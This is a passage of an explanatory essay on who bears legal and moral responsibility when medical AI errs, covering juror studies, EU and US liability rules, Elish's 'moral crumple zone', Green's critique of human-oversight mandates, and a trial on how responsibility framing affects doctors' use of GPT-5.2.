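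In a 2019 JAMA article, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that a doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI is most exposed if the advice departed from standard care, because a court will ask why the doctor didn't notice. A doctor is fairly safe if the advice matched standard care, even if it turns out badly, or if the doctor overrode the AI to give standard care. Price and his colleagues thought this would encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned, which would waste much of its value. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they advised doctors to learn when an algorithm applies and how far to trust it. The standard of care may change, since a court could one day call it careless to ignore a system that most hospitals use.

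Jurors may already be harder on doctors who overrule AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient if no AI was involved, 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% if the AI had found it. The lung cancer results followed a similar pattern. When participants learned that the AI had found the bleed and were also told how often it raised false alarms, 49% sided with the patient.

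Radiologists have a reason to act on the AI's flags even when they think the AI is wrong. An unnecessary scan burdens the patient but seldom leads to a lawsuit, whereas one overruled warning could end up in court. Hospitals that want reviewers to reject false alarms should therefore keep good records of how often the AI raises them.

If the AI acted alone, no doctor made a decision that the patient could challenge. The patient can sue the hospital for choosing the software carelessly or ignoring signs of trouble, or sue the maker over a defective product. Both claims are difficult, because software can miss a tumour even when the hospital has tested and monitored it properly. Radiologists can also miss a tumour without being negligent, but it is easier to judge their mistakes than the software's, because the patient can ask another radiologist whether a competent one would have seen the tumour.

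The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to bring claims against makers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

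The United States has no comparable rule. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a draft Senate bill from October that would require a public meeting on how to divide liability among doctors, hospitals, insurers and developers. On the same day, the AMA warned that doctors could be blamed for AI they can't properly oversee or overrule, and that injured patients might get no compensation. The AMA has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures and carry insurance. The maker of LumineticsCore, the eye-screening system, has said it does this.

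Making the maker pay for harm seems the best arrangement when AI is used by default, because the maker can fix the fault and spread the cost over every customer. The hospital should still pay if it ignored warnings or used the system on the wrong patients. Another option is a no-fault scheme like New Zealand's, which compensates patients for treatment injuries whether or not anyone was careless. It would help more patients, but makers would have less reason to prevent errors unless those whose systems made more errors paid more into the scheme.

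### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

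One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design had misled them.

A later case fits her argument well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking and had recently cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

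Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had relied on one person to monitor the car for hours, even though decades of research had shown that people stop paying attention to automation that usually works. A hospital does much the same if it makes a doctor legally responsible for hundreds of AI-written notes a day.

Bernstein's results suggest that the public doesn't always blame the person closest to the error. Jurors were no harsher on the radiologist when an AI had made the same mistake, and if anything were slightly more forgiving. Doctors seem most at risk of blame when they overrule an AI that was right.

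### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, goes further and argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies reassure the public and let agencies adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human who was supposed to catch it.

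Before an agency uses an algorithm in an important decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

The experiments on reviewers largely support Green's premise, since doctors in several studies corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. But the doctors in the children's emergency department removed most of the invented statements, so a rule requiring their review would have prevented errors. A hospital could meet Green's demand for evidence by measuring how often reviewers catch each kind of error and claiming credit for oversight only where it works. It is harder to show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, since nobody knows what the agencies would have done without the rules.

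### Must someone be answerable?

The usual reply to both arguments is that someone has to be answerable. A patient can question a doctor, ask for an apology or complain to a licensing board, but none of this works with software. The threat of blame may also make people more careful. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a speaker who told physicians that if they use AI, they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

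This is a good argument for holding someone responsible, but not for making that person the reviewer. The executive who decides how many cases a reviewer must check each hour has more control over the result than the reviewer does. British banks must already name a senior manager accountable for each important part of the business. An NHS standard requires a clinical safety officer to approve the safety case before new health software goes live. An organisation that uses AI by default could similarly name one person who answers for the AI's error rate and has the power to switch it off. Reviewers would still answer for their own carelessness, such as approving records without opening them.

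### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

A randomised trial from China tested how doctors use AI when given different instructions about who is responsible. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases. They gave their own answer first, then saw GPT-5.2's answer and reasons, and could change theirs if the two differed. Three groups read a statement about how doctors and AI developers share responsibility and got reminders during the cases. The control group received neither.

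| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | |
| The doctor bears all of it | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Doctor and AI developer share it equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Reminders when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Making doctors fully responsible had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that blame makes reviewers careful. Reminding them of their responsibility at the moment of disagreement seemed to help a great deal. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally may have led doctors to leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure this.

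The results are hard to explain. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups began with similar accuracy and changed their answers about equally often, yet one ended up 22 points ahead of the other. The researchers don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, or how many changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The trial was also small, with exactly 24 doctors left in each group after the researchers excluded nine for failing attention checks. The researchers say they used simple randomisation, but that would produce such an even split only about once in a thousand trials, so the platform may have balanced the groups another way.

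The reminders appeared only when the doctor and the AI disagreed, so they couldn't help with errors that both made. They might also lose their effect once doctors have seen them hundreds of times. The doctors in the trial also knew that no patient could be hurt and nobody could sue them, so a statement on a screen may have affected them quite differently than real legal liability would.
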